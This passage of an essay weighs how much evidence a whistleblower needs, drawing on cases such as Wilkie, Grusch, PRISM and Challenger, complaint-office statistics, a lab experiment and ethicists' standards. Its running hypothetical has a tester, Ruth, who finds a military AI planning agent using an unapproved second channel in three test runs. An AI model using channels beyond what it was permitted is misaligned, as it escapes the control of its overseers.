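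Philip Flood, a former head of ONA, led the second inquiry and reported in July 2004. He described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "thin, ambiguous and incomplete" and criticized the agencies, ONA especially, for not testing their assumptions hard enough. But he found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their conclusions. The parliamentary committee, however, noticed that ONA's judgments had hardened abruptly in September 2002 and wondered whether analysts had been responding, perhaps unconsciously, to the direction of policy.

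The inquiries gave much more support to Wilkie's claim of exaggeration than to any suggestion that ministers knew Iraq was disarmed. Wilkie hadn't known that either. He expected Iraq to have some weapons, so he warned that Saddam might use them. Saddam had none to use, which made that argument against the war wrong but is also why Wilkie's overall judgment looks so good.

He would deserve credit even if the warehouses had not been empty. If the searchers had found a few hundred old shells full of nerve gas in May 2003, his complaint that the public case was stronger than the evidence would have been just as sound, although he would have had much more trouble persuading anyone.

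### The hidden spacecraft

Rotblat, Alibek and Wilkie drew conclusions about things that certainly existed, but David Grusch, a former US Air Force intelligence officer, made a claim about a program that may not exist. From 2019 to 2021 he represented the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, on the Pentagon's task force for unidentified objects. He says that over four years he interviewed more than 40 witnesses, who told him about a secret, decades-long effort to recover crashed craft of "non-human" origin and copy their technology. He says some of them also gave him documents and photographs.

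Grusch hadn't seen the craft himself. He says he asked for access to the program and officials refused. He concluded that the program was real and that its managers were illegally hiding it from Congress.

He was careful about how he reported this. He went to inspectors general first, submitted his public statements to the Pentagon's security reviewers, and testified under oath to a House subcommittee in July 2023. The intelligence community's inspector general had found a complaint of his "credible and urgent", but that finding didn't confirm that anyone had a spacecraft. According to the law firm that represented him, the finding concerned the allegation that officials had concealed information from Congress.

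The All-domain Anomaly Resolution Office, the Pentagon office that investigates UFO sightings, published a historical review in March 2024. It had interviewed about 30 people who claimed to know about hidden programs, and it found no evidence that any government body or company had ever possessed extraterrestrial technology. Some interviewees had described real, highly sensitive programs that had nothing to do with aliens. In one story, a military officer had touched an alien craft. The officer denied this to investigators but said he might once have talked about touching an F-117 stealth fighter. Another supposed program, Kona Blue, was a proposal to the Department of Homeland Security that officials had turned down.

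A witness who saw a strange aircraft under heavy guard in the 1980s had good evidence of a secret program but almost none about where the aircraft came from. Officials would also have posted guards, required signed oaths and refused to answer questions to protect an American stealth fighter. The secrecy was therefore about equally likely whether the aircraft was alien or American, and an American aircraft was far more likely to begin with.

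The review also attributed much of the story to circular reporting, in which a small group of believers repeat one another's claims until they seem to have many sources. Grusch's 40 witnesses would be strong evidence if each had separately seen the same machine, but if most heard about it from the same few colleagues, they amount to only a few independent sources, who may not have seen it themselves.

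Grusch's supporters reply that the office never interviewed him and that people with first-hand knowledge didn't trust it. The office says it invited him several times. Supporters also object that a Pentagon office relied on denials from the agencies and contractors accused of hiding the program. In April 2024, Christopher Mellon, a former Pentagon intelligence official, published a long critique of the review, alleging factual errors and serious omissions.

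Some of these objections are reasonable. A department investigating itself has a conflict of interest, and a search that finds nothing can't prove nothing was there. But after years, the claimants still haven't produced a piece of material or a record that outsiders could check, and the review's explanations for several specific stories are much more convincing than the stories. The objections make the review less conclusive, but they don't add evidence for the spacecraft.

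In June 2025 Joel Schectman and Aruna Viswanatha reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that some of the false beliefs came from deliberate deception. In the 1980s an Air Force colonel gave fake photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near Area 51, the test site in Nevada, to draw attention away from the stealth fighter. For decades, new commanders in certain classified Air Force programs also received a briefing about an invented project called Yankee Blue, which supposedly studied alien antigravity craft, and their superiors made them sign secrecy agreements. The briefing seems to have been a hazing ritual, and many of the officers never learned that it was fake. The defense secretary's office ordered the practice to stop in 2023.

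The Pentagon acknowledged that investigators had found fake classified materials on the subject and said that a later volume would discuss them. Their omission from the 2024 review gives the claimants a legitimate grievance. The reporting still hurts their case more than it helps, because an officer may honestly remember an official briefing, a photograph and a threat of prison, and may have kept the secret from his family for thirty years, even if there was never any craft.

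### "Directly from the servers"

The journalists who first reported on PRISM knew the secret program existed because Edward Snowden, a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), had given them a 41-slide training presentation about collecting data from internet companies. One slide described collection "directly from the servers" of Microsoft, Google, Facebook and other firms.

On 6 June 2013, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA and the FBI were tapping directly into the companies' central servers, and *The Guardian* reported that the NSA had "direct access" to their systems. Many readers took this to mean that an analyst could search anyone's email on a company's machines without the company doing anything. The companies denied giving any such access. Within about a day, the Post had revised its article to remove a statement that the companies took part knowingly and to attribute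 the claim about access more clearly to the slides.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency whose members could see classified material, published a detailed account of how the collection worked in July 2014. An NSA analyst chose a "selector", such as an email address, that the agency believed a foreigner abroad was using. The government sent the selector to the company, usually through the FBI, and the company had to hand over communications to and from that address. On this account, the NSA legally compelled the companies to provide data and did not search their servers itself.

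The slide's wording made the mistake easy. To people who worked on the program, "directly from the servers" probably distinguished PRISM from "upstream" collection, in which the NSA obtains data from the cables and switches that carry internet traffic. Outsiders read this description of where the data came from as a description of how the NSA got in. When a reader asked Snowden later that month what "direct access" meant, he talked mostly about analysts' ability to search databases of material the agencies had already collected, which is a serious but different matter.

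Snowden may not have understood the rules himself. The House intelligence committee claimed in 2016 that he had failed a test on the law governing PRISM and had complained that the test was unfair. His defenders consider the committee's report dishonest, so this claim deserves limited weight. Nobody disputes that he had access to a huge number of documents. His case suggests that access to files about a system can't replace working on it or talking with someone who has.

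Despite the mistake, the story revealed a real and very large program that the public hadn't known about. The oversight board concluded that the core of PRISM was lawful and valuable, but that some parts came close to the constitutional limit, including searches of the collected data for information about Americans. Readers still had reason to object to secret surveillance on that scale, but not on the grounds that the companies had given the NSA unrestricted access to their servers.

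Ruth could easily make the same kind of mistake. If she tells a reporter that the second channel lets the agent send strike orders without human approval, she goes beyond what she observed and makes a claim about where the channel leads. It might lead to an archive or to another officer. In either case, her observation would still be true and worth investigating, but the published story would be wrong about the part that frightened people most.

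### Thirty whistleblowers who mostly knew

Five hand-picked cases can illustrate mistakes, but a larger sample might show what usually happens. For *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) drew 30 cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American organization that supports whistleblowers. They wanted to help policymakers design an office that would receive reports about AI companies. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries. Intelligence is the most common, with a fifth of the cases, and three cases involve the NSA.

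A study of 30 whistleblower cases found that employers or others retaliated in 17 of them and possibly three more, or 57–67%. The retaliation included harassment and dismissal, and four people received death threats. The researchers spent between an hour and a half and three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work. When they couldn't establish something, they gave a range.

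At least 90% of the whistleblowers had what the study calls "complete" knowledge of the wrongdoing, meaning that they knew its general scope and nature, for example that a company was committing mass fraud, but not necessarily the amount. Ruth doesn't meet even this standard. She knows about three odd test runs, but she doesn't know whether there is any wrongdoing.

At most three of the 30 people, then, could have been acting on partial knowledge. Even if all three were, that is too few to estimate how often such people turn out to be right. The whistleblowers were also well placed to find things out. Roughly 80% of the insiders were mid-level employees or executives, and executives made up at least a third of the whole sample.

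The 90% figure may partly reflect hindsight. Anyone filling in that field already knew, from years of reporting and investigation, what the wrongdoing was, so a whistleblower who had guessed correctly from thin evidence could look much like one who had known. Wilkie would be hard to classify. He was right that the threat was exaggerated, but he had no way of knowing that the weapons didn't exist.

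Beri and Baker acknowledge a bigger limitation. Their sample contains only successful whistleblowing, so it leaves out people whose reports had no effect and people who never reported. They gathered some information about colleagues who had kept quiet, but found it too sparse and imprecise to release. They also warn that their lists favor famous cases.

That selection could hide a great many mistakes. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 insiders each see a fragment and report it, and only 300 of them are right. Thirty of the 300 become well known because an investigation confirms what they said. Two of the 700 who were wrong also become well known, perhaps because their stories were so strange. A researcher who studies those 32 will find that about 94% were right, even though 70% of the original reports were mistaken.

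The true proportion could just as easily be reversed, with 700 right and 300 wrong, and the list would look almost the same. We also can't confidently apply the retaliation rate to Ruth. Retaliation may help make a case famous, in which case the sample overstates how common it is. An employee is unlikely to get a Wikipedia page for quietly reporting a fault that then gets fixed, or for reporting one that a colleague had already repaired.

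## How often are warnings unfounded, and whom do they harm?

Some government offices count every report they receive, so their records are a better place to look for mistaken warnings than a list of famous whistleblowers. But the offices count different things, and none deals mainly with people like Ruth.

### What the complaint offices find

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses nuclear reactors and the use of radioactive materials, and it takes safety complaints from anyone, including plant workers. According to its *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report Calendar Year 2024*, the NRC received 261 allegations that year about reactors and materials combined. It substantiated 18% of the reactor allegations and 39% of the materials allegations, some of which were still open. The five-year averages were about 22% for reactors and 47% for materials.

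The Office of Special Counsel takes disclosures of wrongdoing from federal employees. Their success rate looks very low when measured against all disclosures, and much higher when measured against only those that agencies investigated. Its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* counts 2,535 new disclosures, of which the office referred 23 to the heads of agencies for investigation. In the same year it passed on 49 finished agency reports, many of which must have answered earlier referrals. Agencies had substantiated the disclosure at least in part in 30 of these cases and had not substantiated it in 17.

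Of the 47 cases with a stated result, 30 (64%) were confirmed, but those 30 are about 1% of the year's new disclosures. The 64% covers only cases that the office's lawyers had already picked out as promising. Reading the 1% as the share of warnings that were correct would mean counting every disclosure that nobody investigated as a mistake.

From April to September 2025, the Pentagon's inspector general's office closed 13 investigations into whether someone had punished a whistleblower or stopped a service member from talking to Congress or an inspector general, and it substantiated three (DoD OIG, 2026). These figures don't show how many of the original warnings were right, because a whistleblower can be wrong about a hazard and still suffer illegal retaliation. The office's next summary, the DoW OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2026), gives a total of 15 investigations, including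 those into misconduct by senior officials, but does not list the substantiated ones separately.

In the same six months of 2025, DoD OIG also issued three documents about two classified programs. They contained 13 recommendations in total, and the office said it couldn't prepare an unclassified summary of any of the documents. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an insider's warning prompted the work or whether the faults were serious. The intelligence agencies have their own inspectors general, whose cases are not included in any of these figures.

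### An unproven warning may still be true

An investigator who marks a complaint "not substantiated" may have shown that it was wrong or may have learned nothing either way. At the Quad Cities nuclear plant in Illinois, someone complained anonymously that workers were afraid to raise concerns, but the complaint was too vague for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to evaluate. Workers also give up on complaints. The NRC had closed about a quarter of the 2024 discrimination complaints that passed its initial test, and in 83% of those the worker had withdrawn.

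Some offices also demand a great deal of proof. In criminal cases against senior officials, the US Defense Department's Office of Inspector General reports an allegation as substantiated only if a court convicts and sentences someone. Its agents investigated two civilians accused of giving out sensitive procurement information in exchange for sex, found possible misconduct and referred the matter to the agencies concerned, but the case is listed as "not substantiated".

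An investigation's findings can depend on whom the investigators interview. In 2024, Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) inspectors at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida interviewed 12 people from four departments and concluded that those workers felt free to raise concerns. A separate evaluation, based on interviews with about 75 people in operations, found that most operators would not take a nuclear safety concern to their own managers. If the NRC had stopped after the 12 interviews, it might have dismissed the operators' complaints.

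The label "substantiated" can also overstate how much of an allegation was confirmed. A single allegation often contains several concerns, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Allegations Substantiated by CY Received* (2026) counts it if the agency confirmed at least one. For example, the table would include an allegation from a worker who was right about a missing signature but wrong about a cracked pipe.

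The number of true complaints could therefore be well above the number that investigators confirm. Suppose 100 reactor workers complain and investigators confirm 22 of the complaints. If investigators never confirm a false complaint but miss half of the true ones, 44 were true. Of the 78 complaints they did not confirm, 22 (about 28%) were also true.

Ruth can't use any of these percentages as the probability that she is right. Nuclear plants have detailed rules, and an inspector can often look at the equipment, but nobody has comparable rules for a military planning agent. Many NRC allegations also don't concern hazards that a worker has noticed. Discrimination is the largest category, and companies themselves reported 48% of the 2024 wrongdoing concerns. Some of the materials complaints come from consumers who have seen radioactive products, such as gunsights, for sale online. The Office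 of Special Counsel mostly receives reports from civil servants, on subjects ranging from broken elevators to prisoners' unpaid debts, but Ruth works for a contractor.

A manager still has reason to read Ruth's report. Investigators with the power to inspect confirm roughly one reactor complaint in five, even though workers withdraw some complaints and describe others too vaguely to check.

### How a mistaken leak does harm

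If Ruth complains to an inspector general and is wrong, she wastes some of the investigators' time and gives her colleagues an unpleasant few weeks. A leak can do harm she can't limit, because she can't choose who reads it.

A rival could learn something useful from a published warning. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who spied for the Soviet Union at Los Alamos, passed on details of the bomb's design, and historians commonly estimate that this saved Soviet scientists a year or two. But Fuchs gave technical documents to a foreign government, while a newspaper would usually print much less. Officials may also overestimate the damage. Brigadier General Robert Carr, who led the Pentagon's review of Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks, testified in 2013 that he knew of no specific case of someone killed because the documents named them.

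There is therefore evidence that lost secrets can help a rival, but not that a typical leak to a journalist helps much. An accurate description of the second channel might still show an enemy where to attack the agent, whether the program was reckless or sound. If it was sound, the leak would have no benefit to offset the damage.

A rival might also speed up because it overestimated the program. If a newspaper reported that an American AI agent had sent out strike plans without permission, planners in Beijing might conclude that the United States was further ahead and less cautious than it was. There is good evidence that countries race against exaggerated threats. In December 1957 *The Washington Post* helped spread the belief in a "missile gap" by reporting on the secret Gaither report, which warned of a growing Soviet missile threat. The United States had already expanded its own missile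 programs when satellite photographs showed in 1961 that the Soviets had only a handful of missiles that could reach it.

But that leak exaggerated a foreign program to the leaker's own country, so it is only indirect evidence about Ruth. The claim that her mistake would make a rival hurry is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than direct evidence. The rival might instead read the story as a warning about its own agents and slow down.

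A leak can also ruin an innocent colleague. In March 1999, after press reports that China had stolen warhead secrets, Los Alamos fired the scientist Wen Ho Lee and officials gave his name to reporters. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before the case largely collapsed. He pleaded guilty to one of 59 counts, for mishandling data, and the judge apologized to him. In 2006 the government and five news organizations agreed to pay him about $1.6 million to settle his suit over the leaks. The leakers were officials pursuing a suspected spy, not whistleblowers. But in Ruth's story, a reporter could cause the same kind of trouble without naming anyone, because perhaps five engineers could have built the second channel.

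Programs often react to a leak by tightening secrecy. After Manning's leak, President Obama ordered agencies in 2011 to set up programs for detecting insider threats. After Snowden's, the NSA's director said he would cut the number of system administrators by about 90%. The documents in both leaks were genuine, so accurate leaks can provoke this reaction too.

The claim that tighter secrecy makes programs less safe rests only on argument, but the argument is fairly strong. Once sound programs hide their safety reviews more often, a missing review is weaker evidence of danger. The next tester may also never see the test logs that worried Ruth.

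Finally, people may stop believing warnings. Even a largely accurate story could cause this if it got a frightening detail wrong, as the first PRISM reports did. An experiment described below offers some evidence that investigators discount reports, but it studied reports to an authority, not leaks.

Ruth has to weigh all this against what may happen if the program is reckless and she does nothing. She estimates that an agent that is both faulty and unguarded has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe in its first year. Most harms of a mistaken leak are much smaller than an accidental war, and a real problem can go on doing damage for as long as everyone keeps quiet. In the Office of Special Counsel's mining case, federal mine-safety employees revealed that their agency had falsely listed working mines in US Pacific territories as "abandoned", which let it skip inspections the law required.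 Miners there went without those inspections until somebody acted on the warning.

Failing to warn of a real danger isn't always worse than raising a false alarm. A mistaken leak could cause the sort of disaster Ruth was trying to prevent if it led a rival to put a badly tested agent in charge of its own strikes. And if her agent would hit the wrong building less often than tired human planners, delaying it for a year would also lead to deaths.

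### An experiment on protected reporters

Researchers can't easily tell in a real office whether false reports lead people to ignore true ones, because nobody knows how many of the ignored reports were true. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020), in *Whistleblower Protection*, studied the problem in a Hamburg laboratory, where they could see who had misbehaved. They recruited 648 people, nearly all students, and assigned each to one of six versions of a game.

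Each round has four players. An employer can misbehave, in which case the employer gains 50 points and a bystander loses 70. An employee, who knows what the employer did, decides whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor learns whether the employee made a report but not whether it is true. An investigation always uncovers the truth, and if the employer is guilty, the employer is fined 60 points and the bystander's loss falls to 50. The employer can then fire the employee, who loses a wage of 40. The experimenters reshuffled the groups in each of the 30 rounds.

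Half of the employees, chosen at random each round, were less productive than a replacement would be, so the employer had a reason to fire them even if they reported nothing. In one version, the employer could fire anyone. In another, employees who made a report kept their jobs whether or not the report was true, so an unproductive employee could save their job by accusing an innocent employer.

| | No protection | Protection |
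| --- | --- | --- |
| Productive employees who reported real misbehavior | 64% | 89% |
| Unproductive employees who reported real misbehavior | 76% | 97% |
| Productive employees who reported an innocent employer | 14% | 38% |
| Unproductive employees who reported an innocent employer | 23% | 81% |
| Reports that prosecutors investigated | 93% | 65% |
| Misbehavior that went undetected | 29% | 38% |

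Whistleblower protection led to more true reports, but also to many more false ones. Prosecutors then investigated so many fewer reports that a larger share of the misbehavior went undetected. The amount of misbehavior by employers did not change significantly.

The prosecutors had some reason to be cautious. In the game, a prosecutor came out 10 points ahead by investigating a guilty employer and 20 points behind by investigating an innocent one, so investigating raised a prosecutor's expected score only if more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports fell from 71% without protection to 58% with it.

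False reports don't fully explain the prosecutors' behavior, though. In two further versions of the experiment, an employee got protection only if the prosecutor investigated. One of these also required the investigation to confirm the report, which removed the reason to lie. False reports by unproductive employees fell from 72% to 19%, and the share of reports that were true rose from 54% to 76%. Yet prosecutors investigated 79% of reports in both versions. They may have underestimated how reliable reports were from people who could gain protection, even when most of those reports were true. In a 2017 working paper, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider blamed fraudulent claims for weakening prosecutors' incentives to investigate, but the published paper is more cautious.

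Protection worked better in another pair of versions, where a replacement was no more productive than an unproductive employee. Prosecutors became less responsive by almost the same amount, from 94% to 65%. But employers with an unproductive employee misbehaved 32% of the time with protection, compared with 50% without it, perhaps because those employees were about twice as likely to report them.

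The experiment applies to Ruth only loosely. The Hamburg employees knew whether their employer was guilty, so a false report was a lie, whereas Ruth could raise a false alarm in good faith. A real complaint also carries risks the game left out, such as a bad reputation with future employers, so Mechtenberg and colleagues expect fewer unfounded reports outside the laboratory. And a real investigation doesn't always find the truth, especially in a secret program. The experiment is decent evidence that people who receive reports may discount honest reports along with dishonest ones, but the size of the effect could be very different for classified AI work.

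### What happens when reporting gets cheaper

Economists have also modeled false reports, mostly of corporate fraud, and some of this work concerns cash rewards. Bigus and Momsen (2023), in *Whistleblowing*, survey the theory and conclude that rewards strengthen the incentive to expose misconduct but may have unwanted side effects. Mechtenberg and colleagues cite Yehonatan Givati's *A Theory of Whistleblower Rewards* (2016) among the works that discuss such effects, which include unfounded claims. A reward that depends on proof should attract fewer lies than job protection that starts with the report, and the Hamburg results are consistent with this. Such a reward would do little to prevent honest mistakes, since someone who believes a false claim also expects to prove it.

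In Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur's 2009 model, the best response to reports depends on whether people make them to clear their conscience, benefit society or get back at an employer. An investigator might reasonably be warier of reports from an office where many people hold grudges, though those reports can still be right. Conscientious people can also be wrong, for example when they have seen only three bad runs.

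Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel (2019) give investigators a reason not to follow reports too closely, even reliable ones. If investigators come only after someone has complained, the employer can infer from their arrival that there is a whistleblower.

Suppose Ruth's manager thinks there is a 20% chance that she has reported the second channel. If inspectors investigate 90% of the time after a report and 10% of the time without one, their arrival should raise the manager's estimate to about 69%. If the rates are 60% and 40%, it should rise only to about 27%. Ruth would be safer under the second policy and perhaps more willing to report, but the inspectors would ignore four true reports in ten and make many pointless visits. A lower rate of investigation looked like a failure in Hamburg, but it can be part of a sensible policy if inspectors choose it in advance to protect the people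 who report.

When staff are limited, an office can also find fewer faults even though it receives more true warnings. Suppose an inspector general can investigate 20 warnings a year. While reporting is risky, the office receives 20 warnings, of which ten are true, and it finds all ten faults. Better protection for people who report then raises the total to 100 warnings, of which 20 are true. If the office picks 20 of them at random, it will find four faults on average. With enough staff to investigate all 100, it would find 20.

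Something similar may have happened at the Office of Special Counsel. New disclosures rose from 928 in fiscal 2022 to 2,535 in fiscal 2025, while referrals to agency heads fell from 27 to 23. The figures don't show whether the extra disclosures were weak or the office had become less willing to pursue strong ones. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, takes the second view in *Congress Must Protect Whistleblowers After a Year of Attacks* and accuses the office of undercutting its own mandate. The group puts 2025 referrals at 27, which would still be about 1% of disclosures.

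How much a false warning harms later whistleblowers depends partly on how long it takes to check. If Ruth tells an inspector general that the whole program is out of control, investigators may need months to find out that she is wrong. If she gives them the logs of three runs and asks where the second channel leads, an engineer with the right access might answer in an afternoon. Even if she is mistaken, the next tester's report would then hardly be delayed.

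## What standard of evidence do ethicists and laws set?

An engineer might be able to check Ruth's complaint in an afternoon, but Ruth still has to decide whether three bad runs justify making it. Philosophers have proposed conditions for whistleblowing since the early 1980s, and lawmakers have written rules about whom to protect. They disagree about how much evidence an insider needs and what it has to show.

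### De George's conditions

The best-known list comes from Richard De George, an American philosopher who wrote about business. TU Delft's *When is whistle blowing morally required?*, a lesson for engineering students, gives his five conditions, roughly as follows:

1. The organization will do serious and considerable harm to the public.
2. The employee has reported the threat to her immediate superior and concluded that the superior will do nothing effective.
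3. She has tried the other internal procedures, as far as the danger to others and her own safety make reasonable.
4. She has, or can get, evidence that would convince a reasonable, impartial observer that she is right about the threat.
5. She has good reason to believe that revealing the threat will probably prevent the harm at a reasonable cost.

De George thinks an employee may go public if the harm is serious and she has raised it with her superior and tried the other internal procedures. She has a duty to go public only if she also has convincing evidence and good reason to expect success. The Delft lesson doesn't separate permission from duty, so a reader could easily think an employee must meet all five conditions before saying anything.

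De George is therefore more lenient than he first looks. Someone without convincing evidence has no duty to go public, but she may still be permitted to. He is vague about how much evidence she needs for that. His harm condition concerns what the organization *will* do, which nobody can check in advance. Taken literally, the condition would be satisfied by an employee who guessed right but not by a careful engineer whose calculations turned out wrong. He presumably assumed the employee has decent grounds for expecting harm, but that could mean she thinks harm is 30% likely or 80% likely.

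Ruth would struggle to meet the evidence condition. An impartial observer who read her logs would probably agree that the agent had used a channel it shouldn't have. But whether the agent will do serious harm depends on where the channel leads and whether a lock blocks it, and the logs don't show either. An outsider also can't read the logs unless she leaks them, whereas an inspector general with the right clearance can read them and then find out about the lock.

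So on De George's view Ruth probably has no duty to go public, but he still expects employees to report threats to their superiors. It would be strange to demand proof before they do, because an internal report is one of the main ways of getting it.

### Boisjoly and the O-rings

Roger Boisjoly had better evidence than Ruth, but it didn't persuade the decision-makers. He was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the solid rocket boosters for NASA's space shuttle. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments. After a launch in January 1985, when the joints were at about 53°F (12°C), he found that hot gas had got past some of the seals, and he suspected that cold had stiffened the rubber. That July he warned in a memo that a failed joint could kill people.

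On the evening of 27 January 1986, with a freezing night forecast at Cape Canaveral, Boisjoly and his fellow Thiokol engineers argued in a teleconference with NASA that *Challenger* shouldn't launch below 53°F. They had little data, gas had also leaked past the seals on a launch at 75°F, and Boisjoly couldn't calculate how likely the seals were to fail in the cold. After NASA managers objected, Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers and approved the launch. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

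Boisjoly later complained that the managers had reversed the burden of proof. Normally engineers had to show that a launch was safe, but that night they had to show that it was unsafe. His evidence was more than enough to justify a delay under the normal rule, but not under the reversed one. How to judge Ruth's three bad runs also depends on who has the burden of proof. Her leaders ought to have good reasons for running a grave risk, so she doesn't have to prove that the agent will fail. But she can't assume that they have no such reasons just because nobody has told her what they are.

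The philosopher Michael Davis used Boisjoly's case against De George. Davis focused on what Boisjoly did after the disaster, when he gave memos to the presidential commission investigating it and described the teleconference. *On complicity theory* (Kline, 2006) lists Davis's three objections, which Davis called the paradoxes of burden, missing harm and failure.

The paradox of burden arises because De George treats whistleblowing as a kind of rescue. We usually think people must rescue strangers when it requires little sacrifice, but whistleblowers often sacrifice a great deal, so it is hard to see where their duty comes from. The paradox of missing harm is that many admired whistleblowers weren't preventing a serious harm. Boisjoly, for example, testified after the seven astronauts had died. The paradox of failure is that whistleblowers rarely prevent the harm they report, and often have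 little reason to think they will.

Davis proposed basing the duty on complicity, which is moral responsibility for a wrong one contributes to. On his theory, an insider must reveal what they know if they belong to the organization voluntarily, learned the information through their work there, and believe that the organization is committing a serious moral wrong to which their own work will contribute unless they speak. These beliefs must also be justified and true. Davis thought Boisjoly's case fit the theory well. Thiokol was giving the commission a misleading account of what it had known, and Boisjoly would have been part of the deception if he had gone along.

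Kline replied that Davis had misunderstood the older view or misread its model cases, including *Challenger* and the Ford Pinto, a car whose fuel tank could catch fire in a rear-end collision. He also argued that the complicity theory can't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers, even though a disclosure can destroy a company's reputation and its workers can lose their jobs. It's unclear why everyone else should bear that harm if the only purpose is to keep the employee's conscience clean.

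De George has a good answer to Davis on *Challenger*. NASA was going to fly the shuttle again, so Boisjoly's testimony could protect later crews, and NASA did redesign the joint before flights resumed in 1988. Still, Davis seems to have a point, because even if NASA had scrapped the shuttle the day after the accident, Boisjoly would have had a strong reason not to help his employer mislead the commission.

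Davis drops the requirements that the insider be able to convince others and expect to succeed, but he adds a requirement that the insider be right. If Ruth had excellent grounds for thinking the program reckless and it turned out to be sound, then by Davis's conditions she never had a duty to expose it, though nobody should blame her for thinking she did. This requirement can help us judge her afterwards, but it doesn't help her decide, because she can only find out whether her belief is true by looking at the evidence. Davis also requires that the belief be justified, but he doesn't say how strong the evidence for it must be.

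Compartmentalization also makes it hard for her to tell whether she is contributing to anything. She may never learn whether her superiors are citing her 37 successful runs as proof that the agent is safe, which would help get it deployed, or have thrown her results away and started again.

### Adding state secrets

De George and Davis were mostly thinking about companies. An insider who leaks classified information also overrides an elected government's decision to keep it secret, and may put people in danger.

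Boot (2018), in *No Right to Classified Public Whistleblowing*, argues that nobody has a legal or moral right to leak state secrets. He considers leaking always wrong to some degree, because the leaker breaks a promise, violates the duties of their job and fails to respect the way a democracy has allocated power. He accepts that stronger reasons can outweigh this wrong and morally justify some leaks.

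The distinction matters most for people who turn out to be wrong. A right to free speech protects someone who says something foolish, and a right to leak would likewise protect Ruth if she exposed a sound program. The philosopher David Lefkowitz argues that protesters can have a moral right to civil disobedience even when their cause is mistaken. Boot won't extend this right to leaks, because he thinks a wrongful leak is too serious a wrong. He would instead let leakers argue in court that the leak was illegal but justified. This defense could still cover honest mistakes if the court asked whether it was reasonable to believe that the leak served the public.

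The political theorist Rahul Sagar sets the strictest standard. According to a profile in Princeton's alumni magazine (Noden 2016, *Politics*), he thinks a leak must concern an abuse of public authority, rest on "clear and convincing evidence" and not threaten public safety disproportionately. He also thinks leakers must use the least drastic means available and identify themselves, so that the public can examine their motives.

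In American courts, "clear and convincing" evidence is a standard between "more likely than not" and "beyond reasonable doubt". Judges asked by researchers to put a number on it have typically said around 75%. Ruth falls short of that if her credence that the program is reckless is 45%. If she asks whether a safety review exists and doesn't get a yes, her credence should rise to about 85%, using the earlier figures, by which that result is seven times as likely if the program is reckless. (This assumes that the answer and the bad runs are separate pieces of evidence.) So someone in a compartmentalized program could meet Sagar's standard, provided they can find a question that people are allowed to answer.

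Kumar and Santoro, in *A Justification of Whistleblowing*, describe Sagar's more general argument that leakers never know the full context in which officials made a decision or everything that a disclosure might cause. He told Noden that apparent wrongdoing might be "part of a very complicated game being played". Kumar and Santoro answer that requiring such knowledge is "simply too demanding", because everyone acts on partial information and no potential whistleblower could ever meet the requirement. They would let an insider act on evidence of a crime or a gross violation of someone's rights, as long as she discloses nothing she knows to be false or can't adequately support.

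They are right that nobody could meet a demand for complete information, but the exception they offer helps some insiders much more than others. A photograph of guards torturing a prisoner shows a wrong that almost no secret information could excuse. Ruth's log shows a risk, and whether it's wrong to run a risk depends on the reasons for it, which may be in a document she can't see. Sagar's worry about context therefore applies much more to someone who suspects recklessness than to someone who has seen a crime.

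Sagar doesn't think the government can be left to police itself. In *Secrets and Leaks*, a review in the CIA's journal of Sagar's book of the same name, Manosevitz reports that Sagar thinks leakers and the press are better than courts or Congress at uncovering questionable intelligence work. Sagar also thinks all of them are badly placed to judge what they can safely reveal. An insider who doesn't meet his three conditions for leaking shouldn't leak, but can still go to an inspector general, a less drastic step to which those conditions don't apply.

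Delmas is more permissive in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing* (2015). She calls leaking state secrets "political vigilantism" but thinks it can be permissible under three conditions. The government must be hiding either serious wrongdoing or a program the public ought to know about and debate. The leaker should normally try lawful methods first, unless there is reason to think these would be useless. The leaker must also take serious precautions against harm, for example by choosing recipients carefully and removing names. These conditions only concern whether leaking is permissible, and she doesn't treat them as strictly necessary or sufficient.

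The part about public debate changes what an insider must be sure of. Delmas says it didn't matter to Edward Snowden's case that judges disagreed about whether the NSA's surveillance was legal, because the public ought to have known that the program existed. Similarly, Ruth is only about 45% confident that her program is reckless but practically certain that an AI agent will draft plans for air strikes. If citizens ought to debate that, she could satisfy the condition without finding out about the lock.

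This seems too easy, because a government can have good reasons for hiding a program that citizens would love to debate. In Ruth's case, the Pentagon has already announced that it wants AI agents for planning strikes. The secret part is the fault, which is also the part she understands least. But Delmas's condition does suggest what would be useful to disclose. Ruth can support the claim that the military is about to deploy this agent, but not the claim that the agent is out of control.

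Delmas responds to the objection that her view would encourage misguided leaks by saying the risk is "next to null" if the leaker tries lawful channels and minimizes harm. That is hard to accept because careful, experienced reporters still misread a slide in the PRISM story. Editing can protect an undercover agent's name, but it doesn't help much if the leaker and the reporter have misunderstood the same document.

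She limits her argument to countries that are basically democratic. In an authoritarian state, she thinks, people have little or no duty to respect the government's secrecy, so a Chinese researcher would need less justification for breaking it. But the researcher's evidence about whether the program is reckless would be no better, and a mistaken leak could do just as much harm.

### "Reasonable belief" in American law

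Whistleblower laws are narrower in scope than the philosophers' standards. They mostly determine what an employee must believe to be legally protected from punishment for reporting.

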